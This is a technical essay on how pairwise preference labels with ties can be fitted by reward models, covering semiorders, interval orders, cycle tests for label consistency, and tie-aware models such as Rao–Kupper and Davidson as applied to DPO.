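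With one more comparison, the smaller check would detect the contradiction. Suppose the labeller now compares a with d. If the label is a ~ d, the loop a ≻ b ~ c ≻ d ~ a has two strict labels and two ties. If it is a ≻ d, the loop a ≻ d ~ e ≻ f ~ a also has two of each. If it is d ≻ a, the loop a ≻ b ~ c ≻ d ≻ a has three strict labels and one tie. In each case, four of the labels form an offending loop. This is also why long loops need no separate check when every pair has a label.

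### How many patterns fit

The test is informative only if many of the possible label patterns would fail it. Four responses form six pairs, and each pair can receive one of three labels, so there are 3^6 = 729 possible patterns. This count treats the responses as distinct, so a ≻ b and b ≻ a are different patterns.

Of the 729 possible sets of labels on four responses, 219 have transitive strict preferences, according to *Number of partially ordered sets ("posets") with n labeled elements* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Some of these contain one of the two forbidden patterns. The 2+2 pattern has 12 versions, because there are three ways to divide four responses into two pairs and two possible winners in each pair. The 3+1 pattern has 24, because there are four choices for the response that ties with the rest and six ways to order the other three. No set of labels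 on four responses contains both patterns, so 219 − 12 − 24 = 183 remain. OEIS's *Semiorders on n elements* lists the same number.

The sign rule can produce only 75 sets of labels for four responses. Each set sorts the responses into ranked levels, with responses on the same level tied. There is one way to use a single level, and there are 14 ways to use two levels, 36 ways to use three, and 24 ways to use four, which are the strict rankings with no ties.

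| Patterns when every pair has a label | 3 responses | 4 responses | 5 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible patterns | 27 | 729 | 59,049 |
| Transitive strict preference | 19 | 219 | 4,231 |
| Threshold rule | 19 | 183 | 2,371 |
| Sign rule | 13 | 75 | 541 |
| Strict rankings | 6 | 24 | 120 |

With three responses, the six patterns that the threshold rule adds to the sign rule's 13 are the versions of the mortgage pattern.

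A labeller who pressed the three buttons at random would pass the test one time in four on four responses, 4% of the time on five, and about once in 210 billion on ten. A pass on a single prompt with four responses is therefore weak evidence that the labeller has a scale with a threshold, although passes on many such prompts would be stronger evidence.

### What different datasets can reveal

Those figures apply to complete comparisons. A dataset with one labelled pair per prompt always passes the test, however many prompts it has, and even if the labeller has no stable preferences.

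Labels can fail the test only if the comparisons form a loop, so having more responses per prompt isn't enough either. If a labeller compares one reference answer with nine others, the nine labels form no loop, so they can't fail. The same is true if the labeller compares each answer only with the next. In general, n − 1 comparisons can link n responses without forming a loop, and one more comparison closes one. The smallest design whose labels can fail has three responses and all three comparisons.

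Short loops of comparisons are a better test than long ones because a larger share of their possible label patterns cannot fit a scalar with a threshold. In a single ring of three responses, 8 of the 27 possible patterns fail (30%), compared with 22 of 81 (27%) in a ring of four and 84 of 729 (12%) in a ring of six. A developer who can afford a few extra comparisons per prompt would learn more about whether the labels fit by completing triangles and sets of four than by linking distant responses in one big ring.

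Some data collection formats guarantee that the labels pass, so a pass reflects only the format. If a labeller ranks several responses, with ties allowed, and the developer derives a label for each pair from the ranking, the labels always form a weak order. Ratings on a scale also produce a weak order if only equal ratings count as ties. If ratings that differ by at most one point count as ties, the labels always form a semiorder, because the ratings themselves serve as the scores. To find out whether a labeller's own ties are transitive, a developer has to ask about each pair separately and offer a tie option.

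If the same labeller says a ≻ b on Monday and a ~ b on Tuesday, the two labels also form an offending loop, with one strict label and one tie. Disagreements in HelpSteer3-Preference are between different annotators, so they don't show that any one person lacks a scale.

Research on control tasks has used designs with more loops. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learn rewards for a simulated aircraft from comparisons between flights. They compare each new flight with a random batch of earlier ones. The earlier flights are already linked, so the new flight's second comparison closes a loop. All the flights attempt the same task, so loops can run through the whole dataset, whereas a chatbot developer has to create them separately for each prompt. But none of their labels are ties, so the only loops that can fail the test are circles of strict preference.

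### Labels that no network can fit

The cycle test allows each response to have any score, regardless of its text. If a set of labels fails the test, no reward model can reproduce them with a threshold, however large the network. If the labels pass, a particular network may still be unable to reproduce them. Suppose three answers have 100, 200 and 300 words, and the labeller prefers the 200-word answer to both of the others, which tie. Scores of 0, 2 and 0 fit these labels. But a reward model whose score is a fixed multiple of the word count can't fit them, because it always scores the 200-word answer between the other two. This failure comes from the model's restricted form, and a more flexible model would fix it.

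Bewley and colleagues' method happens to separate the two problems. It first uses the Bradley–Terry loss to fit one free number to each flight, then fits a decision tree to predict those numbers from features of the flight. A developer of a chatbot reward model could do something similar by running the cycle test before training. Any mismatch the test predicts comes from conflict between the labels and the threshold rule, and any further mismatch comes from the network or its training.

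### The fewest labels to change

When no scores fit the labels, a natural measure of the misfit is the smallest number of labels that would have to change. Counting deletions instead gives the same number, because any scores that fit the remaining labels also determine new labels for the deleted pairs.

Finding this number is much harder than running the test. If all the labels are strict, the task is to remove the fewest arrows from a network so that no cycles remain. This is the feedback arc set problem. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that the yes-or-no version is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large input. Noga Alon proved in 2006 that the problem remains NP-hard even when every pair has a strict label. The general problem, which also allows ties, is at least as hard.

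A single prompt usually has few enough responses for an exact search to be practical. With four responses, a computer can compare the labels with all 183 patterns that fit and pick the closest. With more responses and complete labels, it can look for a loop of three or four labels that no scalar with a threshold can fit. At least one label in the loop must change, and each has two alternatives, so there are at most eight changes to try. The computer then repeats the search on each result. Finding every repair with up to three changes requires checking at most 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 altered sets of labels.

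Linear programming is a quicker substitute. Even for large sets of labels, it can find the scores that minimise the total amount by which the conditions fail. But this total can be misleading, because it can be close to zero for the 2+2 pattern and the six-answer loop, which no scores fit. With scores of 1 and 0 as above, their strict labels miss the required difference only by the margin γ, which the developer can make as small as desired.

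Even if we know the exact minimum number of label changes, we can't tell from the comparisons alone which label is wrong. Changing any one of the four labels on the loop can repair a 2+2 pattern. The labeller may have overlooked a difference in one of the two ties or imagined a difference in one of the two strict labels.

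## What a failed test says about the labeller

A set of labels can fail the test because of one careless label or because it pools labels from people with different standards. But if a single labeller repeats the comparisons and produces the same forbidden pattern, that labeller isn't applying the threshold rule, and the pattern gives some clues about what they are doing instead.

### Responses that are hard to place

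Suppose a user asks why a program keeps crashing. Answers a, b and c are short, and the labeller can judge the quality of each to within a narrow range. Answer d runs to 3,000 words, with some good ideas and several digressions, and the labeller has only a rough sense of how good it is:

- a: [4, 5]
- b: [2, 3]
- c: [0, 1]
- d: [0, 5]

The labeller prefers one answer to another only if the first answer's whole range lies above the second's. So a ≻ b, b ≻ c and a ≻ c, but d's range overlaps all three, so d ties with each. No scalar with a fixed threshold can fit this 3+1 pattern.

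A relation that comes from intervals in this way is an interval order. Semiorders are the special case in which all the intervals have the same length. In *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals*, Fishburn (1970) proved that a transitive, irreflexive relation on a finite set is an interval order exactly when it contains no 2+2 pattern.

Isaak's proof treats the two ends of each interval as separate unknowns, which also gives a cycle test for intervals that works when some pairs have no label. A strict label x ≻ y requires lower(x) > upper(y), and a tie x ~ y requires upper(x) ≥ lower(y). If a loop contains a strict label and never has two ties in a row, these inequalities chain together to imply that a number is greater than itself, which is impossible. If there is no such loop, intervals fit the labels. Two ties in a row, as in the 3+1 pattern, break the chain because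 the first inequality ends at the lower end of an interval and the second starts at its upper end. The six mortgage answers in three formats formed a loop that alternated strict labels and ties, so intervals can't fit them either.

The trace, which combines wins and losses into one ranking, also fails here. *Interval Orders, Semiorders and Ordered Groups* (Pouzet and Zaguia, 2017) shows that in an interval order wins alone still rank every pair, as do losses alone, but the two rankings can conflict. The long answer ties with c for last place by wins, because it beats nothing, and with a for first place by losses, because nothing beats it.

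A reward model can deal with this by giving each response a score m and a width w, and predicting x ≻ y when m(x) − m(y) > w(x) + w(y). If m is the midpoint of the interval and w is half its length, the short answers a, b and c have scores of 4.5, 2.5 and 0.5 and widths of 0.5, while the long answer has a score and a width of 2.5. Predicting the width takes little extra computation, but the developer must then decide what to maximise. The long answer is level with b if the developer uses the midpoint, with c if they use the lower end, and with a if they use the upper end.

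If the labeller is unsure how good the long answer is, more time or a reliable summary should turn some of the ties into strict labels. Ties that remain after a careful reading need another explanation.

### Qualities that conflict

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot what a blood test result means. The labeller rates each answer for accuracy and tone, and declares a tie unless one answer is better on both. Four answers have these ratings, with accuracy first:

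- a: (4, 1)
- b: (3, 0)
- c: (1, 4)
- d: (0, 3)

Suppose a labeller calls a tie whenever one answer is more accurate and the other has a better tone. If answer a beats b on both qualities, c beats d on both, and every other pair is a tie of this kind, the labels form a 2+2 pattern. The same rule can produce a 3+1 pattern. Answers rated (5, 2), (4, 1) and (3, 0) for accuracy and tone form a chain, and a very kind but useless answer rated (0, 6) ties with all of them.

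This labeller notices every difference, even a single point on one quality. The labeller reports ties because they are unwilling to trade one quality against the other.

The philosopher Joseph Raz discussed a case like this, in which someone chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the careers aren't equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Luce himself presented a version of this "small-improvement argument" for preferences in 1958 and attributed it to Howard Raiffa.

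If b is the musical career, a the legal one and a⁺ the improved legal one, the judgements are a⁺ ≻ a, a ~ b and a⁺ ~ b. The three mortgage answers have the same pattern, so the argument refutes the sign rule but not the threshold rule.

To rule out a fixed threshold, the tie has to remain after more than one noticeable improvement. If a⁺⁺ is noticeably better than a⁺ and still ties with b, the labels form a 3+1 pattern, which rules out a fixed threshold, although b might just be hard to place. If instead b has a noticeably better version, b⁺, that ties with a, then the labels a⁺ ≻ a, b⁺ ≻ b, a⁺ ~ b and b⁺ ~ a form a 2+2 pattern. Intervals of any length fail to represent this pattern, so poor discrimination on a single scale can't explain it.

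Chang (2005) makes much the same point in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, without mentioning labels. The philosopher Joshua Gert had proposed that each item has a range of values, and that one item is better than another if its range lies wholly above the other's. Chang objects that, on this account, if two items' ranges overlap, anything better than the item with the higher top must also be better than the other. In the hard cases Chang has in mind, either item can improve without becoming better than the other. Fishburn's theorem implies that no interval order allows this.

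Sometimes even two qualities are too few. In Chang's example, there are three fruit juices (apple, orange and pineapple), and none is tastier than another. A mixture of any two may be better than either of its ingredients but not better than the third juice, so each mixture ties with the juice it leaves out. If a tie means that neither drink is better on every quality, then each of these three ties requires a quality on which the juice is at least as good as the mixture.

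Two qualities can't produce all three ties, because two of the ties would have to rely on the same quality. Suppose that on this quality apple is at least as good as orange-pineapple, and orange is at least as good as apple-pineapple. Orange-pineapple beats orange on every quality, and apple-pineapple beats apple, so apple ≥ orange-pineapple > orange ≥ apple-pineapple > apple, which is impossible. Three qualities are enough. For example, apple, orange and pineapple could score (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), while orange-pineapple, apple-pineapple and apple-orange score (1, 3, 3), (3, 1, 3) and (3, 3, 1).

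Any transitive set of labels on a finite set of responses fits some list of qualities under this rule. Aleskerov and colleagues trace this result to work by Dushnik and Miller in 1941. Two qualities are always enough for up to five responses, so Chang's example, with six drinks, is the smallest possible one that needs more than two.

### Incomparable, on a par or undecided

A labeller who produces a 2+2 pattern may think the tied responses are incomparable, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as having no positive value relation between them. Or the labeller may think they are on a par, in Chang's sense. Parity is supposed to be a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, so items on a par are still comparable.

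Chang's main argument for this is about Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang claims that a small difference in one respect can't turn comparability into incomparability, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

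Chang's reasoning looks rather like the argument that a heap of sand never stops being a heap. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang relies illicitly on the vagueness of "is comparable with".

Vagueness might also account for the ties. Suppose the labeller of the blood test answers believes that overall quality is a weighted average of accuracy and tone, but finds any weight on accuracy from 30% to 70% reasonable. The labeller declares a tie unless one answer wins at every weight in that range. Answer a, at (4, 1), loses to d, at (0, 3), by 0.2 if accuracy counts for 30%, but wins by 2.2 if it counts for 70%, so they tie. The other labels also come out as before, so a labeller who thinks the answers are comparable but doesn't know exactly how to compare them produces the same 2+2 pattern.

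*The small improvement argument* (2008) uses this kind of indeterminacy to argue that small improvements don't establish incomparability in a strict sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit, by contrast, thought that some comparisons would remain imprecise even if we knew all the facts and our concepts were not vague.

A third explanation is that the labeller has one scale but changes standards from pair to pair. Adding accuracy and tone gives the blood test answers a, b, c and d scores of 5, 3, 5 and 3. The labeller might require a lead of more than 1 when two answers are similar in character, as a and b are, and more than 3 when they are very different. A lead of 2 is then enough for a to beat b and for c to beat d, but not for a to beat d or for c to beat b, so one score per response reproduces the 2+2 pattern.

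Aleskerov and colleagues show that, on a finite set, a scalar with a separate threshold for each pair can fit any labels that contain no cycle of strict preference. Any scores that respect every strict label will work, with each pair's threshold set just below the difference in scores if the label is strict, and at or above it if the label is a tie. The result is more informative if the strict labels are also transitive. They cite a result by Nakamura that the thresholds can then obey the triangle inequality, so that the threshold for x and y is at most the sum of the thresholds for x and z and for z and y. The thresholds can then behave like distances, with larger thresholds for responses that are less alike.

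So a developer who cares only about the strict labels can often keep a scalar reward even when the labels fail the test. The response with the highest reward will never lose to another available response. But the developer can't predict from the rewards alone which pairs will tie.

We can't tell which of these accounts is right from pairwise labels with one tie button. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, follow the economists Eliaz and Ok in allowing four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Separate buttons for the last two would help distinguish indifference from indecision, if labellers use them consistently. They wouldn't show whether the indecision comes from vague weights or from something deeper. That may not matter much for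 a reward model, since the labels are the same either way.

### Cycles of strict labels

None of the explanations so far can produce a cycle of strict preference. Amos Tversky described a simple rule that can in 1969, the lexicographic semiorder. Suppose a labeller compares translations of a letter by accuracy first. If accuracy differs by more than 1 point, the more accurate translation wins. Otherwise the better style wins. Three translations have these ratings for accuracy and style:

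- x: (0, 3)
- y: (1, 2)
- z: (2, 1)

Translations x and y differ by only 1 point in accuracy, so the labeller decides on style and prefers x. The labeller prefers y to z for the same reason. But z is 2 points more accurate than x, so the labeller prefers z to x. The labels form the cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x.

Each criterion can be represented separately, accuracy by a scalar with a threshold of 1 and style by an ordinary ranking. The accuracy judgements have the same pattern as the three mortgage answers. The cycle appears because the labeller uses style to break ties in accuracy, and those ties are not transitive.

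The labeller who flipped a coin between similar mortgage answers could also produce a cycle, but only one time in four. A labeller following Tversky's rule produces the same cycle every time, so repeating the comparisons is a good way to distinguish them. If the cycle persists, the developer could ask about accuracy and style separately and fit a score to each. That would recover the labeller's rule, although none of the three translations would be best under it. How often real people behave like this is an empirical question.

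### Models with more than one number per response

The richer models that researchers have proposed mostly address either conflicts between qualities or cycles. Drago and colleagues' model is for conflicts. It gives each option a vector of utilities, and the probabilities of the four answers depend on how the two vectors differ. With two qualities, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's lead on each. The four probabilities are proportional to

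- first better: exp((δ₁ + δ₂)/2)
- second better: exp(−(δ₁ + δ₂)/2)
- equivalent: exp(α)
- incomparable: exp(γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β)

where α and β reflect how readily the labeller gives the last two answers, and γ is the labeller's sensitivity to conflict. For example, set α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1. For the blood test answers a and d, whose differences are 4 and −2, the probability of "incomparable" is 94%. For a and b, which differ by 1 on both qualities, it is 17%, and the most likely answer, at 47%, is that a is better. With a single quality and no "incomparable" answer, the formula reduces to the Davidson model, and without "equivalent" as well it becomes Bradley–Terry.

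The vectors make training harder. Under Bradley–Terry, the loss is a convex function of the difference in scores, so it has no misleading local minima in that difference. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with two or more qualities can have a convex loss and also behave sensibly in extreme cases. Roughly, the label "incomparable" should be very likely when one option is far ahead on accuracy and the other is far ahead on tone, whichever option is which. If the loss were convex, "incomparable" would also have to be very likely halfway between these two cases, where the options are identical. Training may therefore stop at a local optimum, and the guaranteed accuracy gets worse as labellers answer "incomparable" more often.

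The developer also can't read the separate qualities off the fitted vectors. With two qualities, the labels don't show which is which. With three or more, infinitely many rotations of the vectors fit equally well, although the sum of the qualities is the same in all of them. The developer must choose the number of qualities in advance, and finding the smallest number that fits is NP-hard. Training a policy on vectors generally gives a set of options, none better than another on every quality, so someone still has to choose among them.

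Cycles require a model that compares responses directly. The most flexible kind reads two responses together and predicts the winner, so it can represent any pattern of strict labels. But comparing ten responses takes 45 predictions, whereas a scalar model needs to score each response only once. The General Preference Model reduces the cost by giving each response a vector v and computing a preference score

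s(x, y) = v(x)ᵀ W v(y),

where W is a matrix that makes s(y, x) = −s(x, y). The probability that x wins is σ(s(x, y)). In two dimensions, we can picture each response as an arrow of length 1 on a clock face. With a suitable W, an arrow beats every other arrow less than half a turn ahead of it. Three arrows a third of a turn apart form a cycle, and each beats the next with probability 70%.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness. Suppose a fourth translation is better than all three in the cycle. In two dimensions, it would have to have all three within half a turn ahead of it, but three arrows in the same half of the clock can't form a cycle. More dimensions help in some cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number, some cycle leaves no room for a response that beats every member. They therefore add an ordinary scalar reward:

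s(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + v(x)ᵀ W v(y).

With arrows of length 1 and the same W, the cyclic part always lies between −1 and 1. A reward of 2 for the excellent translation and 0 for the others then makes it beat all three. Huang and colleagues report better results than both Bradley–Terry and the General Preference Model on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, including a gain of 1.23% with the small language model Gemma-2B-it. But their training data contain only winners and losers, and the formula has no tie outcome, so the model can't represent a labeller who declares two responses incomparable, though it can represent one with cyclic preferences.

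If preferences are cyclic, there may be no best response. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) use a closely related model and aim for a Nash equilibrium instead. Without the penalty terms that developers usually add, this is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If each translation in the cycle beats the next with the same probability, the equilibrium is to choose one of the three at random. This gives the developer a well-defined target, but the developer has to give up the idea that the chatbot should always return the highest-scoring response.

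The table shows how many of the 729 possible patterns on four responses each approach can fit when every pair has a label. The pairwise model in the last row needs a tie outcome, which the developer would have to add to the models above.

| Approach | What it has to supply | Patterns it fits | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | A score per response | 183 | Transitive ties |
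| Intervals | A score and a width per response | 207 | An obvious number to maximise |
| Better on every quality | A vector per response | 219 | A single ranking |
| A threshold for each pair | A score per response and a threshold per pair | 543 | Predicting ties from scores alone |
| Pairwise model | A judgement per pair | 729 | Any guarantee of a best response |

The last approach fits every pattern of labels, including those of a labeller who answers at random, so a better fit is weak evidence for a richer model.

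### A pass does not prove that ties came from a threshold

Labels can also pass the test when the labeller has no threshold at all. The five mortgage answers in the staircase table passed. But suppose the labeller notices every difference in accuracy and tone, declares a tie unless one answer is better on both, and rates the answers as follows:

- a: (4, 5)
- b: (5, 2)
- c: (3, 3)
- d: (1, 4)
- e: (2, 1)

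These ratings reproduce all ten labels. Answers a and b tie because b is more accurate and a has a better tone, and the labeller notices both differences. Rabinovitch proved in 1978 that three qualities are enough to reproduce any finite semiorder in this way. So whenever every pair has a label and the labels pass the test, a labeller with perfect discrimination and three criteria could have produced them.

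The test often misses conflicts between qualities in small sets of responses. If two qualities are unrelated and no two responses have equal ratings, this labeller's judgements on four responses will pass the test seven times in eight. With 20 such prompts, all 20 would pass about 7% of the time.

Edited responses give a more direct test. The developer takes two responses that tie, a and b, writes a noticeably better version of each, a⁺ and b⁺, and checks that the labeller prefers a⁺ to a and b⁺ to b. The labeller then compares a⁺ with b and b⁺ with a. Under the threshold rule, the two-pair axiom requires at least one of the improved versions to win. Ties in both comparisons would rule out a threshold, even one that varied from response to response. If an improved version does win, the developer can still ask which of the original responses is more accurate and which has the better tone.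 A labeller who confidently names a different response for each question did not call the tie because the responses seemed the same.

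## Threshold models for noisy labels

The forbidden patterns and the cycle test apply to a labeller who gives the same label every time, but real labellers may label the same pair differently on different occasions. If each label is a random draw whose odds depend on the score gap, the label probabilities must still satisfy certain constraints, which semiorders describe.

### Semiorders inside the Bradley–Terry model

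Take a labeller who must always choose a winner and follows the Bradley–Terry model. Pick a level λ of at least 1/2, and list the pairs in which x beats y with probability above λ. Because σ rises with the gap in scores,

P(x beats y) > λ exactly when r(x) − r(y) > log(λ/(1 − λ)).

This is the threshold rule, with log(λ/(1 − λ)) as the threshold. For λ = 0.75 it is 1.10. So if "clearly better" means "wins more than 75% of the time", the clearly-better relation is a semiorder, and the same goes for any other level. For example, let four answers a, b, c and d score 2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0:

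| Level λ | Threshold | Pairs above the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | all six |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | all except c over d |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | a over c, a over d, b over d |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | a over d |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | none |

The semiorders are nested, since raising the level only removes pairs, and they never disagree about the ranking of the answers. Roberts (1969), in *Homogeneous Families of Semiorders and the Theory of Probabilistic Consistency*, studied such families, whose members may be one person's preferences at different times or the preferences of several people. He examined various conditions that researchers had proposed for calling preferences probabilistically consistent. He showed that almost all of them are equivalent, and that they amount more or less to having a consistent family of semiorders.

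### What the probabilities can rule out

The argument holds for any strictly increasing σ. If the chance of winning is such a function of the score gap, the pairs whose chance of winning is above a given level form a semiorder. A 2+2 or 3+1 pattern at any one level therefore rules out Bradley–Terry and every other model of this kind.

The four mortgage answers from the earlier example come in two formats, with one correct and one flawed answer in each. The labeller has no tie button. A correct answer beats a flawed one 90% of the time within a format but only 70% of the time across formats. The two correct answers split evenly, as do the two flawed ones. Only the within-format win rates exceed λ = 0.8, so the preferences at that threshold form a 2+2 pattern, which no model of this kind can fit.

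Nothing looks wrong at λ = 0.6 or λ = 0.95, so we have to check every level at which some pair drops out. The check also takes a lot of labels. With 25 repeats per pair, the difference between 90% and 70% is less than two standard errors; with 100 repeats, it is between three and four. Few people could compare the same two answers 100 times without remembering what they said before.

Win rates can give a semiorder at every level and still not fit a model based on score gaps. Suppose a beats b 70% of the time, b beats c 60%, c beats d 65%, a beats c 80%, b beats d 85% and a beats d 90%. Each level gives a semiorder with the ranking a, b, c, d. Because a beats b more often than c beats d, the gap from a to b must be larger than the gap from c to d. But b also beats d more often than a beats c, and both of those gaps include the gap from b to c, so the gap from c to d must be larger than the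 gap from a to b. No scores can meet both conditions. Scott and Suppes proved that no check of a fixed size is enough for this problem of comparing differences.

A simpler necessary condition is strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that if x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, then x beats z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that this condition holds for a broad family of models based on score gaps, including those with ties if each tie counts as half a win.

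The small-improvement argument also works against this condition. In a version attributed to the statistician L. J. Savage, a child picks a bicycle over a pony half the time, but always picks a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one. Strong transitivity then requires the child to pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, which seems absurd.

He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, report that experiments often find such violations, and analyse a model that allows them. It divides the gap by a measure of how different the two options are:

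P(x beats y) = F((u(x) − u(y))/d(x, y)),

where F is increasing and d behaves like a distance. They prove that choices on a finite set fit this model exactly when they are moderately transitive. This means that if x beats y 60% of the time and y beats z 80% of the time, x must beat z more than 60% of the time, whereas strong transitivity demands at least 80%. (The only exception is that all three probabilities may be equal.)

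At any fixed level, the model is a scalar with a separate threshold for each pair, proportional to d(x, y). These are the thresholds that obey the triangle inequality in Nakamura's result. With σ as F, the model fits the mortgage answers if both correct answers have a utility of 1, both flawed answers have a utility of 0, and answers in different formats are 2.6 times as far apart as answers in the same format.

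### A threshold on a noisy difference

We can give ties a probability by starting from the noise model behind σ. Suppose a labeller comparing x and y perceives the gap g = r(x) − r(y) plus random noise, and chooses x if the total is above zero. If the noise has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1.81, the probability of choosing x is σ(g), as in Bradley–Terry.

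Rao and Kupper's change, as Chen and colleagues recount, was to add a threshold of perception, α. If the perceived gap is above α, the labeller prefers x. If it is below −α, they prefer y. Anything in between is a tie. The probabilities are therefore

- P(x ≻ y) = σ(g − α)
- P(y ≻ x) = σ(−g − α)
- P(x ~ y) = 1 − σ(g − α) − σ(−g − α).

With ν = e^α, P(x ≻ y) is e^r(x)/(e^r(x) + νe^r(y)), and the probability of a tie is (ν² − 1) × P(x ≻ y) × P(y ≻ x). When ν = 1, there is no threshold and the model is Bradley–Terry. When ν = 3, α is 1.10, and two responses with equal rewards tie half the time and each win a quarter of the time.

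The formulas describe one pair at a time and don't specify whether the noise belongs to the responses or to the comparisons. If the labeller forms one noisy impression of each response and keeps it for the whole session, all the labels from that session come from one set of numbers and a fixed threshold. They therefore always pass the cycle test, even if they change from day to day. If the noise is fresh for every comparison, the labels can fail the test by chance. With ν = 3 and three equally good answers, they fail 7 times in 32 (22%). A developer who finds a few offending loops in labels collected once per pair should therefore not conclude much from them.

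### Davidson's model

Davidson started instead from the choice axiom that Luce published in 1959, three years after the theory of semiorders. For a pair, the axiom requires the probability that x wins divided by the probability that y wins to be e^(r(x) − r(y)), however common ties are. The Rao–Kupper model violates this. With ν = 3 and r(x) − r(y) = 1, x wins 4.4 times as often as y, but the axiom requires 2.7 times.

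The axiom does not determine how often ties occur, so Davidson added a second condition, that the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(x ~ y) = 2ν√(P(x ≻ y) × P(y ≻ x)).

Together with the axiom, this fixes the ratios of the three outcomes. The probabilities of x winning, y winning and a tie are proportional to e^(g/2), e^(−g/2) and 2ν. In full,

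P(x ≻ y) = e^(g/2)/(e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2) + 2ν).

This ν is on a different scale from Rao and Kupper's. Setting it to 0 removes ties, and setting it to 1 makes equal responses tie half the time.

At ν = 1, the probability that x wins simplifies to σ(g/2)², and the probability of a tie to 2σ(g/2)σ(−g/2). These are the probabilities we would get if the labeller made two independent Bradley–Terry comparisons, each with the gap halved, and called a tie whenever they disagreed. The training loss is then −2 log σ(g/2) for a win and, apart from a constant, −log σ(g/2) − log σ(−g/2) for a tie. This is twice the loss of plain Bradley–Terry with each tie counted as half a win for each side, except that Davidson's scores are twice as large. The common practice of counting ties as half-wins is therefore equivalent to fitting Davidson's model with ν = 1.

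### How much the two models differ

| Gap in scores | Rao–Kupper, ν = 3: win / tie / loss | Davidson, ν = 1: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 4 | 95% / 5% / 0.6% | 78% / 21% / 1.4% |

A win for the better response becomes more likely than a tie when the reward gap exceeds 0.85 in the Rao–Kupper model and 1.39 in Davidson's. The general formulas for these gaps are log(ν − 2/ν) and 2 log(2ν), respectively.

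Much of the difference in the table is due to units, because a fitted Davidson model can spread its scores further apart. It is better to compare the models on pairs where the better response wins equally often. If it wins 90% of the time, the Rao–Kupper model predicts 8.8% ties and 1.2% losses, and Davidson's predicts 9.7% ties and 0.3% losses. The predicted tie rates are nearly the same, and the models differ mainly in how often they predict a labeller will pick the clearly worse response. Detecting this difference would take hundreds of labels on lopsided pairs.

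The disagreement can be tested without fitting scores. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the share of ties divided by the product of the two win shares is the same for every pair (8 if ν = 3). Under Davidson's model, the squared tie share divided by that product is the same for every pair (4 if ν = 1).

Under both models, if the labeller repeats each comparison many times and the developer keeps the most common label, the results form a semiorder, with a threshold of 0.85 or 1.39 in the examples above. The cycle test then applies to these labels as it would to a labeller without noise. But ties must be frequent enough. If ν is 2 or less in the Rao–Kupper model, or 1/2 or less in Davidson's, a tie is never the single most common label, even for two equally good responses.

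### When the noise vanishes

Both models contain Luce's threshold rule as a limit. Let the labeller have utilities u, a fixed threshold δ and noise of size s. Dividing everything by s gives the Rao–Kupper model with r = u/s and α = δ/s, so

P(x ≻ y) = σ((u(x) − u(y) − δ)/s).

As s shrinks towards zero, this probability goes to 1 if x leads by more than δ and to 0 if x leads by less. For Davidson's model, let r = u/s and 2ν = e^(δ/2s). The weights for x winning, y winning and a tie then have exponents u(x) − u(y), u(y) − u(x) and δ, all divided by 2s. As s shrinks, the probability of the outcome with the largest exponent goes to 1. That outcome is a tie if neither response leads by δ or more. In both models, a lead of exactly δ gives a win or a tie with equal probability in the limit, whereas under the threshold rule it is always a tie.

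The three mortgage answers from the start, with utilities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0 and a threshold of 1, show how fast this happens. If noise is drawn independently for each comparison, a Rao–Kupper labeller with s = 1 gives all three original labels (two ties and a win for a over c) 10% of the time. This rises to 85% with s = 0.1 and above 99.9% with s = 0.02.

In both limits ν has to grow as the noise falls. If the developer fixes ν and only the scores grow, the threshold shrinks relative to the scores, and every real difference eventually produces a strict label. Fixing ν can also prevent a model from reproducing labels that fit a threshold perfectly. If we fit the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3 to one copy of each mortgage label, the best scores are 1.80, 0.90 and 0. Between neighbouring answers, the model then gives the better one a 45% chance of winning and a tie a 43% chance, although the labeller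 called both pairs ties. If we fit ν as well, the scores and threshold can grow together without limit, making the labels more and more probable under the model. A developer therefore has to choose ν beforehand, penalise large scores, or have enough noisy labels to estimate ν.

### Training on tied pairs

In their experiments with direct preference optimisation (DPO), Chen and colleagues chose ν beforehand, setting it to 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson on the assumption that evenly matched responses tie half the time. In DPO the gap between two responses is

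β × (log-ratio of x − log-ratio of y),

where a response's log-ratio measures how much likelier the language model has become to write it than the starting model was. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model.

On a tied pair, both losses push the reward gap towards zero, but the Rao–Kupper loss pushes harder. At a gap of 2, its slope is 0.67, compared with 0.23 for the Davidson loss. On strict labels alone, the Rao–Kupper loss is the ordinary DPO loss with a fixed margin, so the winner has to lead by an extra 1.10 to reach the same loss.

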